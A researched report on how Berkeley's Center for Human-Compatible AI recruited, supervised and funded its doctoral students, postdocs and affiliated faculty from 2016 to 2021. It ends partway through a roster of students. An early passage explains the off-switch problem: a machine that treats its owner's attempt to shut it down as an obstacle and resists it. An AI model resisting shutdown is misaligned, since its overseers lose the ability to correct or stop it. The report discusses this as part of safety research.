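# How the Center for Human-Compatible AI staffed its research, 2016–2021: doctoral students, postdocs and affiliated faculty

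## What was CHAI, and how does a university center get its researchers?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. It works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The launch notice in CHAI's *News* archive is dated 29 August 2016. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science, founded and leads the center, and seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan joined him at the start. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the center.

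Doctoral students did most of CHAI's research over those five years. The center had few engineers and few postdocs (researchers with doctorates in fixed-term posts), and many professors at Berkeley and elsewhere lent it their time or their names. Students were part of the plan from the first week. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, quotes Russell as hoping "to find some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and to start training them.

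Most computer scientists knew Russell not for safety but for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, puts its reach at almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries. Because of the textbook, a student who came to Russell to work on safety also got an adviser whose name would count in an ordinary academic job search. In explaining its grant, Open Philanthropy described him as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, though a funder has good reason to speak well of someone it has just funded.

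In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) presents the center's aim as a break with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it. If the designer gets the objective wrong, a more capable machine pursues the wrong thing more effectively. His example is the software that picks what people see on social media. Companies set it to maximize engagement, and he argues that it drove users toward extremes.

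CHAI's alternative is a machine that serves people's preferences without knowing for certain what they are, and learns about them from what people do. The formal version is the assistance game, which CHAI researchers first published as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The machine's uncertainty makes it defer to people. Suppose a robot is about to act and its owner reaches for the off switch. A robot with a fixed and certain objective would treat the owner's hand as an obstacle, but one that is unsure what the owner wants would treat it as evidence that the owner doesn't want the action, and would stop because that serves the owner better. Russell concedes in his 2020 report that a machine can still resist shutdown if it wrongly takes its knowledge of human preferences to be perfect.

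Russell said in an interview for *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016) that his objective was "primarily to look at these long-term questions", and that any useful software along the way would be a bonus. The same article covers a center at the University of Southern California whose directors wanted to apply existing AI to social problems. Work on Russell's questions did not end in a product and needed mathematics and patience more than a large engineering staff, so it suited doctoral theses fairly well.

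In 2016 people who wanted to do such research for a living had few places to go. Andrew Critch wrote *Interested in AI Alignment?*, an appeal to prospective students, while CHAI was "just forming". (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people actually want.) He pointed them to the new center; to his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a two-minute walk from campus; and to two company laboratories in the area, OpenAI and Google Brain. Two years earlier, he recalled, it had been "pretty hard to find tenured faculty" who would take on a student or postdoc for alignment work. Critch was recruiting, so some salesmanship is to be expected, but Open Philanthropy found funding similarly scarce and knew of nobody else likely to support the center on a substantial scale in the near future.

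In the press, Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* gave a slightly different picture, describing Berkeley as joining "a growing list of reputable institutions" concerned with dangerous AI. Both descriptions can be true, because an institution can be on the list without having what matters to a student of 22, a professor able and willing to supervise a doctorate on the subject.

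### How a doctoral student reaches a center

A company that wants a safety team advertises jobs, chooses among the applicants, pays the people it hires and tells them what to work on. A university center can do little of this. CHAI does not appear to be a legal entity of its own, since its *Privacy Policy* names the Regents of the University of California as the party responsible for the data CHAI holds. It is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), a much larger group of professors and students, and shares BAIR's floor space.

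University departments, not centers, admit doctoral students. On its *Work With Us* page, CHAI directs prospective students to the relevant Berkeley graduate program and warns that it is "unable to review or give feedback on your application". Applicants may mention CHAI in their applications, and its researchers are happy to discuss supervision with those Berkeley admits. In his appeal, Critch likewise offered to help people find an adviser after admission, and he relied on the ordinary admissions process to screen them.

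The separation is not complete, because the professors have roles in both places. Several of CHAI's lead professors sat on BAIR's admissions committee, and Russell reported in 2020 that the committee was noticing more and more applicants who mentioned CHAI in their statements. A professor can also ask people to apply. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who belongs to BAIR, CHAI and a third group on health, uses her entry in CHAI's *Our People* to tell prospective students to apply to Berkeley and mention her name. CHAI's faculty therefore had a say in who came, but they had it as members of a department, alongside colleagues with other research to staff.

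An admitted student still needs an adviser. Russell and his closest Berkeley colleagues at CHAI, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, all teach in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), so that department's rules matter most. Under the department's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), a newcomer without an adviser gets a temporary one and spends two semesters going to group meetings and trying out small projects. The student has to declare a permanent adviser by the end of the second semester, and a student who cannot find one cannot continue in the program. CHAI's first students would have had an earlier edition of the handbook, so details may have changed.

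The permanent adviser supervises the research, chairs the dissertation committee and decides when the thesis is ready. In EECS the adviser must be a professor, with few exceptions. Someone from another department can serve by special request, and a distinguished outsider needs a regular Berkeley professor as co-adviser. This rule limits a center's growth, because hiring a staff scientist does not make room for more doctoral students unless a professor agrees to share the supervision.

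Doctoral students also usually rely on their advisers for funding. EECS tells its students that the adviser is the "first person to turn to for help with financial support". Students usually work part-time on a professor's project as graduate student researchers, and the professor's grant typically covers both stipend and tuition. UC Berkeley's *Grant and Fellowship Databases* page lists these research posts, along with teaching posts, among the most common ways to pay for a graduate degree there. Some students bring their own funding. Alyssa Li Dayan, one of Russell's students, won a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation. A professor who accepts a student without such funding takes on years of expense, and the department keeps only a limited reserve for students whose adviser runs short of money. It advises students who want to move to a new research group to ask first whether that professor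 has funding for the coming semester.

Russell already had grants for his own and his students' research before 2016, but Open Philanthropy understood that he had committed most of that money and would not announce a center without much more. A later Open Philanthropy grant specifically funded research by graduate students and postdocs at CHAI.

Doctoral training is slow. UC Berkeley's *About the Program* page gives 5.5 to 6 years as the normal time for an EECS doctorate. Students spend part of the early years on courses and on an oral examination they must pass to stay, and they also have to teach. A third-year student taking the qualifying examination, which requires enough expertise to produce a dissertation, "may be only in the early stages of a research project". Berkeley is typical. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend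 broad field of doctorate* gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program, or 6.9 from the start of graduate school, for American scientists and engineers who finished in 2019. Five to seven years is a fair rule of thumb for computer science. Students then leave, at the point when they are most useful to the group.

Someone who read about CHAI's launch and applied that autumn could start in fall 2017 and, on Berkeley's normal schedule, would finish in the first half of 2023. The founding grant ran for five years from 2016, so the center could not wait for students it had attracted. Its first papers had to come from people already at Berkeley, and they did. The original CIRL paper, with Russell's doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell as first author, came out in the month of the launch.

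Russell's 2020 report lists what CHAI gave students beyond what their department already supplied: two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, a few graduate courses on safety, the chance to mentor interns, and advice from people besides their own advisers. By his account, students valued the informal side more: older students helping younger ones, daily contact with the rest of BAIR, productive disagreement, and the freedom to choose research on moral grounds. Russell was describing his own center to supporters, but the ranking is believable, since a good part of what a center offers is the chance to work near the right people.

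### Who worked there, and for whom

Because a center employs so few people directly, "a CHAI researcher" could mean somebody on any of several payrolls.

| Role | What the person does | Who employs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Studies for a PhD and does research under a professor | The university, through a part-time research or teaching post, unless a fellowship pays |
| Postdoc | Does research on a fixed-term post after the doctorate, usually before a permanent job | The university |
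| Research engineer | Writes code and runs experiments, usually without a doctorate | The university or an outside organization |
| Faculty investigator | Helps lead the center's research as a professor, advises students, shares responsibility for the program | The professor's own university |
| Affiliate | Keeps a formal tie to the center while working elsewhere | Another department, university or organization |

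A postdoc comes closest to an ordinary hire, because the center can advertise the post and choose the person. In *Postdoc fellowships available at Berkeley*, Russell (2021) invited applications for a new one-year CHAI fellowship, renewable up to three years and paid on the University of California's scales. CHAI later lengthened the first term to two years. Candidates needed a doctorate and a record of published research, but did not need earlier work on controlling AI.

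It is harder to tell who employed CHAI's engineers. Russell's 2022 report mentions two, Steven Wang and Cody Wild, but doesn't name their employer. Engineers like them could have been employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires staff and buys services for university research groups, including CHAI. Someone could therefore work at CHAI every day without being a university employee.

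Affiliates are the loosest category. The eight CHAI added between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 included Jakob Foerster, an engineering professor at Oxford; Niko Kolodny, who chaired Berkeley's philosophy department; and Brian Christian, an author who is not a professor. Each already earned a living elsewhere. An affiliate might write papers with CHAI's students or do little more than attend the workshop, so the title alone does not show how involved someone was.

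### How many people

The April 2022 report lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them doctoral students), and 5 staff at the center. It also mentions "many" undergraduate researchers and interns, without giving a number.

The same sentence appears in the September 2020 report, so Russell and his staff reprinted an old count in 2022. The later report also lists changes from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, which allow a rough correction. Eight new affiliates would raise the total from 18 to 26 if nobody left. Eight graduate students also arrived, but six doctoral students who joined in fall 2020 may already be in the September figure. Russell reports that six students completed doctorates and took jobs, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was finishing a postdoc before taking a job at Oregon State University, so five is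 the better number. That leaves between 22 and 28 doctoral students at the end of 2021.

The figure of "roughly 25" therefore still holds, but the affiliate count is probably too low. By the printed figures, five out of six of the center's graduate and postdoctoral researchers were doctoral students, and there were nearly three doctoral students for every faculty investigator. The students were unevenly distributed among the faculty. All six who arrived in fall 2020, a record number for the center, came to study with Russell and Dragan.

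## Who paid for the researchers, and what did the money buy?

Each of those students needed five or six years of pay and tuition, and most of the money CHAI raised came from Open Philanthropy, whose founding grant of $5,555,550 averaged about $1.1 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. At its yearly average, the grant would have covered between half and three quarters of the first year's spending and less than a sixth of the later annual spending.

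Russell had some other money for himself and his students. About $340,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, had promised about $1.5 million over ten years, or only about $150,000 a year. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy thought the competition for that grant was stiff and decided the size of its own grant without waiting for the result. The application probably failed, since Russell's April 2022 report describes the center's main support as gifts from organizations and individuals.

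Open Philanthropy expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, discuss it with colleagues and perhaps make a career of it. It also expected that people already working on the subject would have more time for it, and that a well-funded center at a major university would help secure AI safety's place in mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy was partway through studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very commonly included funding new centers. This supports funding a center less than it might seem, because successful efforts alone can't show how often a funder paid for a center and no field followed.

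It also thought that long-term support would help Russell recruit, which is easy to believe when students depend so heavily on their advisers' grants.

### A forecast with no published score

Open Philanthropy attached a forecast to the grant, giving a 50% chance that two years later the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

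CHAI would have needed another donor to spend $2 million a year, even if Russell had used up all the Future of Life Institute and DARPA money within those two years. That money would have come to $310,000 a year, and adding the Leverhulme money and the founding grant brings the total to about $1.57 million a year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave BERI a further $403,890 to help CHAI over 18 months, and counting that as CHAI's spending raises the total to about $1.84 million a year.

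Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a score for the forecast. It began recording such predictions only in early 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *Internal Forecasts*), so CHAI's was among the earliest. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the whole collection without mentioning CHAI. By March 2022, 1,345 predictions had come due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false. They usually did this when a grant came up for renewal, so somebody probably looked at CHAI's forecast around the time its grant was renewed in January 2021. Even a published score would deserve some caution, because staff typically scored their own predictions (Prieto 2022).

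### How many students could the grant carry?

An offer letter is a good place to find the price of a Berkeley doctoral student. On GradCafe, a forum for graduate applicants, a user called hopefullycsgrad quoted one that promised:

- a stipend of about $24,550 for the academic year
- about $17,655 in registration fees, including health and dental insurance
- $15,100 in nonresident tuition, if applicable
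- up to $18,390 for full-time research in the summer

The total is $75,695 a year, or $60,595 for a student who doesn't owe nonresident tuition. The post has no date and doesn't name the department, though the username suggests it is computer science.

The stipend in the letter is reasonable for the later years of the founding grant, judging by official pay rates. The University of California's *Table 22 Student Titles Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* (2020) lists full-time monthly pay for a graduate researcher on the seventh of ten steps as $5,380 from October 2019 and $5,541 from October 2020. Nine months at half-time would pay $24,210 at the older rate and $24,936 at the newer one, and the stipend falls between these amounts.

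Half-time is the right assumption for students' research jobs because they also have to study. At the University of California, San Francisco, *Budgeting Graduate Students on Mentor's Sponsored Research Grant* limits them to half-time research jobs while classes are in session and allows full-time work from June to August. The grant that pays a student's salary must normally pay tuition and fees too, so the cost of a student should include all three.

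The letter leaves out overhead, the share a university takes for buildings and administration. The rate depends on the funder, so the 10% in this table is only an illustration.

| Student | Cost per year | Students the founding grant could carry | Yearly cost of 25 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, no overhead | $60,595 | 18 | $1.51 million |
| Resident, 10% overhead | $66,655 | 16 | $1.67 million |
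| Nonresident, no overhead | $75,695 | 14 | $1.89 million |
| Nonresident, 10% overhead | $83,265 | 13 | $2.08 million |

At these prices, the founding grant could have paid for 13 to 18 students if CHAI had spent it on nothing else. But CHAI had other expenses, including its in-person workshop. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation by a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, puts the workshop's cost at about $1,000 per attendee. The May 2019 workshop had 85 attendees, so it cost about $85,000, roughly as much as a doctoral student for a year. If half the grant went to postdocs, staff and events, the other half would have paid for six to nine students.

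A doctorate of five and a half years costs about $416,000 at $75,695 a year, so the $5.56 million would have paid for 13 complete doctorates.

CHAI nevertheless had roughly 25 doctoral students. Founders Pledge wrote that CHAI was "funding and training" 25 to 30 in the 2020–21 academic year. "Training" is a fair description, but "funding" is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic unless it includes money that never passed through the center.

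Some of that money came as fellowships. Alyssa Li Dayan had a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who was writing a doctorate on machine ethics, won one from the Simons Institute for its program on the theory of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Adam Gleave, by then in his fifth year, joined Open Philanthropy's 2022 class of AI fellows. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* gives the cost as about $1.84 million over five years for eleven people, or about $167,000 each. Good Ventures, a foundation, funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, so a CHAI student with an outside fellowship could still depend on the center's main donor.

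Advisers' other grants presumably paid for more students. Russell's DARPA and Leverhulme money was partly for this, and Abbeel and Dragan had separate reasons to employ students in their robotics research.

Berkeley paid for students while they taught. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) covers academic student employees, mostly teaching assistants. In 2025–26, a half-time assistant at Berkeley on the first pay level earns $37,960, and the university also covers $24,762 in tuition, fees and health insurance, not counting any benefits for dependents. Wages were much lower in CHAI's early years. The lowest salaried rate for these jobs has risen by about 52% since 2022. Without that increase, the current wage would be about $25,000, very close to the stipend in the offer letter. If a student taught for a full academic year, a research grant would have had to cover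 little of that year's cost beyond the summer.

It isn't possible to say how many of the 25 students each source supported. But CHAI clearly had more students than its founding grant could pay for, and as a result it probably had less say over what they worked on. A student on a Hertz fellowship didn't need CHAI's money and could follow any idea an adviser would supervise.

### Why some of the money went through BERI

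Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI by paying BERI to hire people and buy things for it. BERI incorporated in February 2017, with a volunteer executive director who already worked full-time on AI safety. In its proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) argued that a small nonprofit could act faster than a university because it could make spending decisions quickly and had few restrictions on what it could buy. BERI also said it could "try before we buy", usually by giving contractors a small project for about two months before offering them anything larger.

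The proposal included two examples. CHAI had arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff weren't available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI tried to hire its own through the university. Until then, Smitha Milli, who was about to start her doctorate at Berkeley, had been running the website she had built. She wrote that the developer usually finished requests the same day and that she could now focus more on research. Grant proposals naturally quote people who were pleased with the help, but maintaining a website was still a poor use of a future researcher's time.

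BERI also argued that young academics, who advance by publishing, gain little from tidying up a software package or reproducing someone else's results, however useful that work is to their group. An engineer who wants a job in industry, it said, can point to the same work as an accomplishment. So a machine learning engineer came first on the list of people BERI wanted to hire for CHAI, ahead of a typesetter and an illustrator, among others.

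In July 2017, Open Philanthropy granted BERI the $403,890 it had requested to cover a year and a half. Open Philanthropy said its impression was that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. Of the total, $241,400 was for contractors working with CHAI and $162,490 was for BERI's core operations. That 40% is a lot to pay for an intermediary, although BERI hoped to spread the cost by serving other groups, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Outsiders can't easily judge whether CHAI got good value, because BERI planned to track its contractors' hours and researchers' satisfaction but share the results only with funders, in confidence.

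In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 so that BERI could hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, temporarily or permanently. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, conversations with professors and students had persuaded the grantmaker that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support.

In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, including one year of support for machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll and two years of support for CHAI. A separate grant that month went directly to the university for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists that grant at $200,000 over two years, enough to fund one student and part of another at the cost given in the offer letter.

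Before the 2021 renewal, these grants totaled about $5.76 million for the university and $1.36 million for BERI, so nearly a fifth of the money was outside the university's hiring and purchasing system.

BERI later bought computing for CHAI as well, with $1,126,160 from Open Philanthropy. The money was for an in-house cluster, a part-time administrator to help run it, and other computing resources. The award probably dates from February 2022, because a later grant to BERI refers to support in that month. It was slightly more than one year's share of the founding grant, or enough to cover a doctoral student's costs for about 15 years.

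The later grant was for interns. Open Philanthropy first set it at $500,000 over two years, to pay for stipends, software and computing. After an update in May 2025, it was $1,050,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

### The 2021 renewal

CHAI's other donors gave far less than Open Philanthropy. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists the center's funding as of June 2022 as more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's share is about 95%, though the list doesn't include the professors' own research grants. Small gifts made almost no difference to the number of students CHAI could support. In *Spring Donations* (2021), CHAI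 thanked Founders Pledge for $2,330 and its online donors for $17,746, which together would have paid for a doctoral student for about three months.

Most of the $17.1 million came from Open Philanthropy's January 2021 renewal of the founding grant for another five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the renewal at $11,955,246, following an update in April 2024. The original figure was lower. If the EA Forum total covers only grants made directly to the university, subtracting the 2016 and 2019 grants leaves roughly $11.4 million for the original renewal, so the update added about $600,000.

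Open Philanthropy wrote that the longer commitment and larger sum would let CHAI "expand its research and student training". At the updated figure, the center had about $2.4 million a year, a little more than twice what the founding grant had provided. This was more than the $2 million in the 2016 forecast, but about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had thought the center could eventually use.

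At the cost per student in the offer letter, the renewal's $2.4 million a year would fund 31 students if CHAI spent it on nothing else. But students became more expensive during the grant. If pay for research posts rose by 52%, as the lowest teaching rate did, and tuition and fees stayed the same, each student would cost about $98,000 a year. The renewal would then fund 24 students, about as many as CHAI already had.

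## Which professors took part, and what did affiliation involve?

CHAI could not add students through funding alone, because every student needed a professor to supervise the thesis. It started with eight professors. Open Philanthropy listed Russell as the leader and the other seven as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators", without specifying who held which role.

| Professor | University in 2016 | Field |
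|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Most of AI, including reasoning under uncertainty and planning |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robotics and reinforcement learning |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Human-robot interaction |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Psychology and cognitive science |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Automated reasoning and planning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Causality and game theory |
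| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Game theory and computerized markets |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning |

Most of these fields are fairly clearly relevant to assistance games. In such a game, the machine has to work out what people want by watching them. Abbeel had already built helicopters that learned similarly, using expert demonstrations to master aerobatics only exceptional pilots can perform. Dragan designs robots that work with and around people, so her algorithms have to account for what a person will do next as well as the robot's own task.

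Griffiths builds mathematical models of thinking, often by comparing what people do with the best possible solution to the problem they face. A machine that learns what people want from their behavior should account for the difference, so that it doesn't infer that a weak chess player who loses a queen by mistake wanted to lose it.

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, is relevant because an assistance game has at least two players. Wellman had applied it to online commerce, finance and cybersecurity. Halpern also worked on game theory, and on how to divide blame when several agents cause harm together. Baveja, who publishes as Satinder Singh, was an expert in how machines learn from reward. Selman's work on planning and reasoning has the least obvious connection to the center's research, since improvements in those areas would help any AI system, whether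 or not it defers to people.

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators. The ninth was almost certainly Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies how people learn, reason and make decisions, because Russell's 2020 report describes her and Griffiths as CHAI investigators at Princeton. Investigators evidently had few obligations, since none of the roughly 180 publications in the report's appendix is hers. CHAI's later publication list does include a 2022 work she co-wrote on criminal intent and moral judgment, a subject not closely related to CHAI's research on AI off switches.

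### Sharing a student

Russell, Abbeel and Dragan all advised Dylan Hadfield-Menell, according to CHAI's *Spotlights*, a page of student profiles from his fourth year at Berkeley. The three co-wrote the 2016 CIRL paper with him, and the same four wrote the off-switch paper in 2017. Another student, Smitha Milli, joined them that year for a paper on treating the objective a designer writes down only as evidence of what the designer wants.

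The CIRL paper is a good example of what three advisers can add. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches an expert who ignores it. In CIRL, the person can deliberately teach the machine, which is likely to be much faster. Abbeel studied learning from experts, Dragan studied interaction between people and robots, and Russell worried about machines with the wrong objective. Outsiders can't tell who contributed which idea, but a student with only one of these advisers would have been less likely to combine them.

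Co-advising was common. CHAI's biographies name the advisers of 14 doctoral students who started by 2021, and eight of them had at least two. Dragan and Russell advised both Lawrence Chan and Micah Carroll, and Abbeel and Russell advised Thanard Kurutach. Four others had one adviser from CHAI and one Berkeley professor (Claire Tomlin, Jiantao Jiao, Sanjit Seshia or Trevor Darrell) whom CHAI does not list as an investigator or an affiliate.

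CHAI couldn't hire professors, so these outside advisers were useful to it. Each brought expertise, a research group and quite possibly some grant money, without having to join the center.

Russell advised 12 of the 14, alone or jointly. Abbeel and Dragan each advised three, and Griffiths advised one. These counts are rough, because many biographies name no adviser and CHAI may not have counted every student in Abbeel's and Dragan's own robotics groups. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that Russell advised most of CHAI's doctoral students.

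Students also worked with professors who weren't their advisers. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a robotics student, joined Hadfield-Menell and Vael Gates, a student of Griffiths's, to develop a more realistic assistance game. Dragan and Griffiths guided the work, and having a psychologist, Griffiths, among the investigators changed the mathematics in this project. Earlier solutions had assumed that the person and the robot were perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. In the new version, the person acts partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets the person's actions accordingly.

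### Cornell and Michigan

Russell's 2020 report describes CHAI as a center with branches at Cornell and Michigan, but he listed their work in the appendix rather than among the main results. Halpern is an author of 27 publications in the appendix, Wellman of 11, Baveja of five and Selman of one. These 44 publications are about a quarter of the total, and none has Russell, Abbeel, Dragan or Griffiths as a co-author. Griffiths, by contrast, wrote seven of the listed papers with at least one of his three Berkeley colleagues.

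Some of the branches' work fits CHAI's aims well. Baveja co-wrote one paper on inferring what a person wants over a series of tasks and another on how a machine can ask about side effects before it acts. But the papers on electing a leader in a computer network and pricing in simultaneous auctions look like work that Halpern and Wellman would have done anyway. The auction paper is dated 2012, four years before CHAI existed. So the 44 publications are weak evidence that the branches did anything because of CHAI.

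Some of the Cornell and Michigan professors' many co-authors were probably their students. CHAI doesn't seem to have counted these students as its own, since it lists nobody from either university among its graduate students and alumni. The closest to an exception is Oliver Richardson, who wrote a paper with Halpern at Cornell. Russell's 2022 report names him as a new collaborator who would work alongside Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley.

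Money may partly explain this. Open Philanthropy made the founding grant to Berkeley and did not describe a share for the other two universities. Without a share, four established professors had little reason to build a program around someone else's center, and the word "branch" overstates what they had.

### What affiliates did

The eight affiliates who joined the existing 18 by the end of 2021 varied widely in how involved they were with CHAI's students.

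| New affiliate | Post | Known involvement with CHAI's students |
|---|---|---|
| Moritz Hardt | Computer science, Berkeley, and a Max Planck institute in Tübingen | Five papers with Smitha Milli by the end of 2021 |
| Jakob Foerster | Engineering, Oxford | Two papers with Michael Dennis in 2021 |
| Tom Lenaerts | Machine learning, Université Libre de Bruxelles | Research with Dennis during a visit |
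| Nika Haghtalab | Computer science, Berkeley | Later advised Mark Bedaywi, who started in 2024, jointly with Russell |
| Brian Christian | Author | Went to seminars and workshops; two students commented on his book |
| Vincent Corruble | Computer science, Sorbonne | Visited in summer 2019 |
| Rediet Abebe | Computer science, Berkeley | None in CHAI's biography |
| Niko Kolodny | Philosophy, Berkeley | None in CHAI's biography |

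A shared paper or student is the best evidence of a working relationship, and by that standard Hardt's was the strongest. Three of his five papers with Milli appear in the 2020 report, and Dragan co-wrote two of those three. He was therefore working with a CHAI student and a CHAI professor before Russell reported him as a new affiliate.

New affiliates had often worked with the center before they received the title. Corruble visited the year before he became an affiliate, and Lenaerts became one after his own stay. Russell's 2020 report lists Christian as affiliated since early 2017, but the 2022 report counts him as new. He may therefore already have been among the 18, so adding all eight new names could count him twice.

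Lenaerts's visit also connected Berkeley indirectly with CHAI's Cornell branch. Lenaerts, a professor from Brussels, and Dennis, a Berkeley student, studied "translucent players", an idea from that branch that Halpern had developed with Rafael Pass. A translucent player expects that others may find out if he changes his strategy, which can give him a reason to cooperate even when he would otherwise gain by cheating. No more direct route from the Cornell branch to Dennis's work on the idea is on record.

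Several other affiliates repeatedly wrote papers with students. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, wrote three with Hadfield-Menell, including one that compares designing an AI system's objective to writing a contract that can't cover every eventuality. Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, both Berkeley professors on CHAI's current list of affiliates, wrote several with the doctoral student Dan Hendrycks.

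The philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday contributed by teaching a graduate course, *Foundations for Beneficial AI*, with Russell and the economist Shachar Kariv in spring 2020. The course mainly covered how to make decisions on behalf of many people who want different things, a problem philosophers and economists had studied long before CHAI researchers took it up.

Siddharth Srivastava, a former postdoc in Russell's group, linked CHAI to Arizona State University. His doctoral student there, Pulkit Verma, was formally affiliated with CHAI, and Russell's 2022 report includes a paper the two wrote with a third colleague. CHAI's doctoral affiliates could therefore study at other universities, which makes the absence of any from Cornell or Michigan more noticeable.

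For some affiliates, the title is the only evidence of involvement. By September 2026 CHAI listed 30 affiliates, including the political scientist John Zysman, the sociologist Marion Fourcade and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined California's Supreme Court in 2015. Their biographies describe distinguished careers but mention no work at CHAI. They may well have attended seminars or advised Russell informally, which would leave little record. In his 2020 report, Russell also promised every student access to advice from affiliate faculty, but that doesn't show how many students used it.

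### Professors with other commitments

Even the investigators closest to the students had other commitments. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI during 2016 and 2017, while CHAI was getting started. The two jobs didn't necessarily conflict, since people at OpenAI also worked on safety. Still, CHAI's biography of him lists six current research interests, mostly kinds of machine learning, with AI safety last.

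Griffiths and Lombrozo left for Princeton. Lombrozo planned to move in July 2018, and both were there by September 2020. Both remained investigators, and Griffiths kept working with his former colleagues. Gates, who finished at Berkeley in 2021, had an adviser at Princeton by then. Fisac and Buchak also took posts at Princeton, Fisac as an assistant professor.

In his 2020 report, Russell suggests that this cluster at Princeton could lead to another center concerned with the risks of AI. That's a reasonable hope, but Berkeley still lost two of its investigators, one of whom had been advising a CHAI student.

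The loss also means that CHAI's ratio of nearly three students per investigator understates the supervisory load. By September 2020 only Russell, Abbeel and Dragan were still at Berkeley. If they had supervised all of the roughly 25 students, they would have had about eight each, on top of any students CHAI didn't count. The outside co-advisers were therefore important.

CHAI's biographies don't reliably record later moves. Lombrozo's still lists her 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, and Dragan's doesn't mention that she later joined Google DeepMind. Hardt and Abebe, two of the four Berkeley professors among the new affiliates, now work in Tübingen. Halpern no longer appears on CHAI's faculty list.

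Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, both Berkeley computer scientists, have joined that list, bringing the number of investigators at Berkeley to five. Pierson works mainly on inequality and health care, and Chang on public health and human behavior.

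## Where did the doctoral students come from?

At least 27 people studied for Berkeley doctorates as part of CHAI between August 2016 and the end of 2021. Five had started at Berkeley before the center opened. Most of those whose earlier subjects are on record had studied computer science or mathematics, and only one did a doctorate in a field close to cognitive science.

The total depends on who counts as a CHAI student. The roster below includes anyone who was working toward a doctorate at Berkeley during those years if CHAI or the student described the work as part of the center, regardless of who funded it. Cassidy Laidlaw had a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship, and Scott Emmons thanks the Department of Energy on his website for a fellowship. A count based on CHAI's payroll would leave out both students while their fellowships lasted, even though Russell advised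 Emmons just as he advised students funded by grants.

The roster leaves out interns, master's students, students at other universities (such as Pulkit Verma at Arizona State) and anyone who began in 2022 or later. The year is when the student started the doctorate, which for some was well before joining CHAI. A dash marks a detail missing from CHAI's current biographies.

| Student | Began | Previous university and field | Adviser |
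|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012 | Berkeley, electrical engineering and computer science | — (worked in Shankar Sastry's lab) |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013 | — | — |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013 | MIT, master of engineering | Abbeel, Dragan, Russell |
| Rohin Shah | 2014 | — | Abbeel, Dragan, Russell |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015 | Philosophy, sociology and political theory | — |
| Michael Dennis | 2016 | Theoretical computer science | — |
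| Vael Gates | 2016 | — | Griffiths |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016 | MIT, mathematics and computer science | Abbeel, Russell |
| Adam Gleave | 2017 | Cambridge, machine learning | — |
| Smitha Milli | 2017 | — | — |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018 | Chicago | — |
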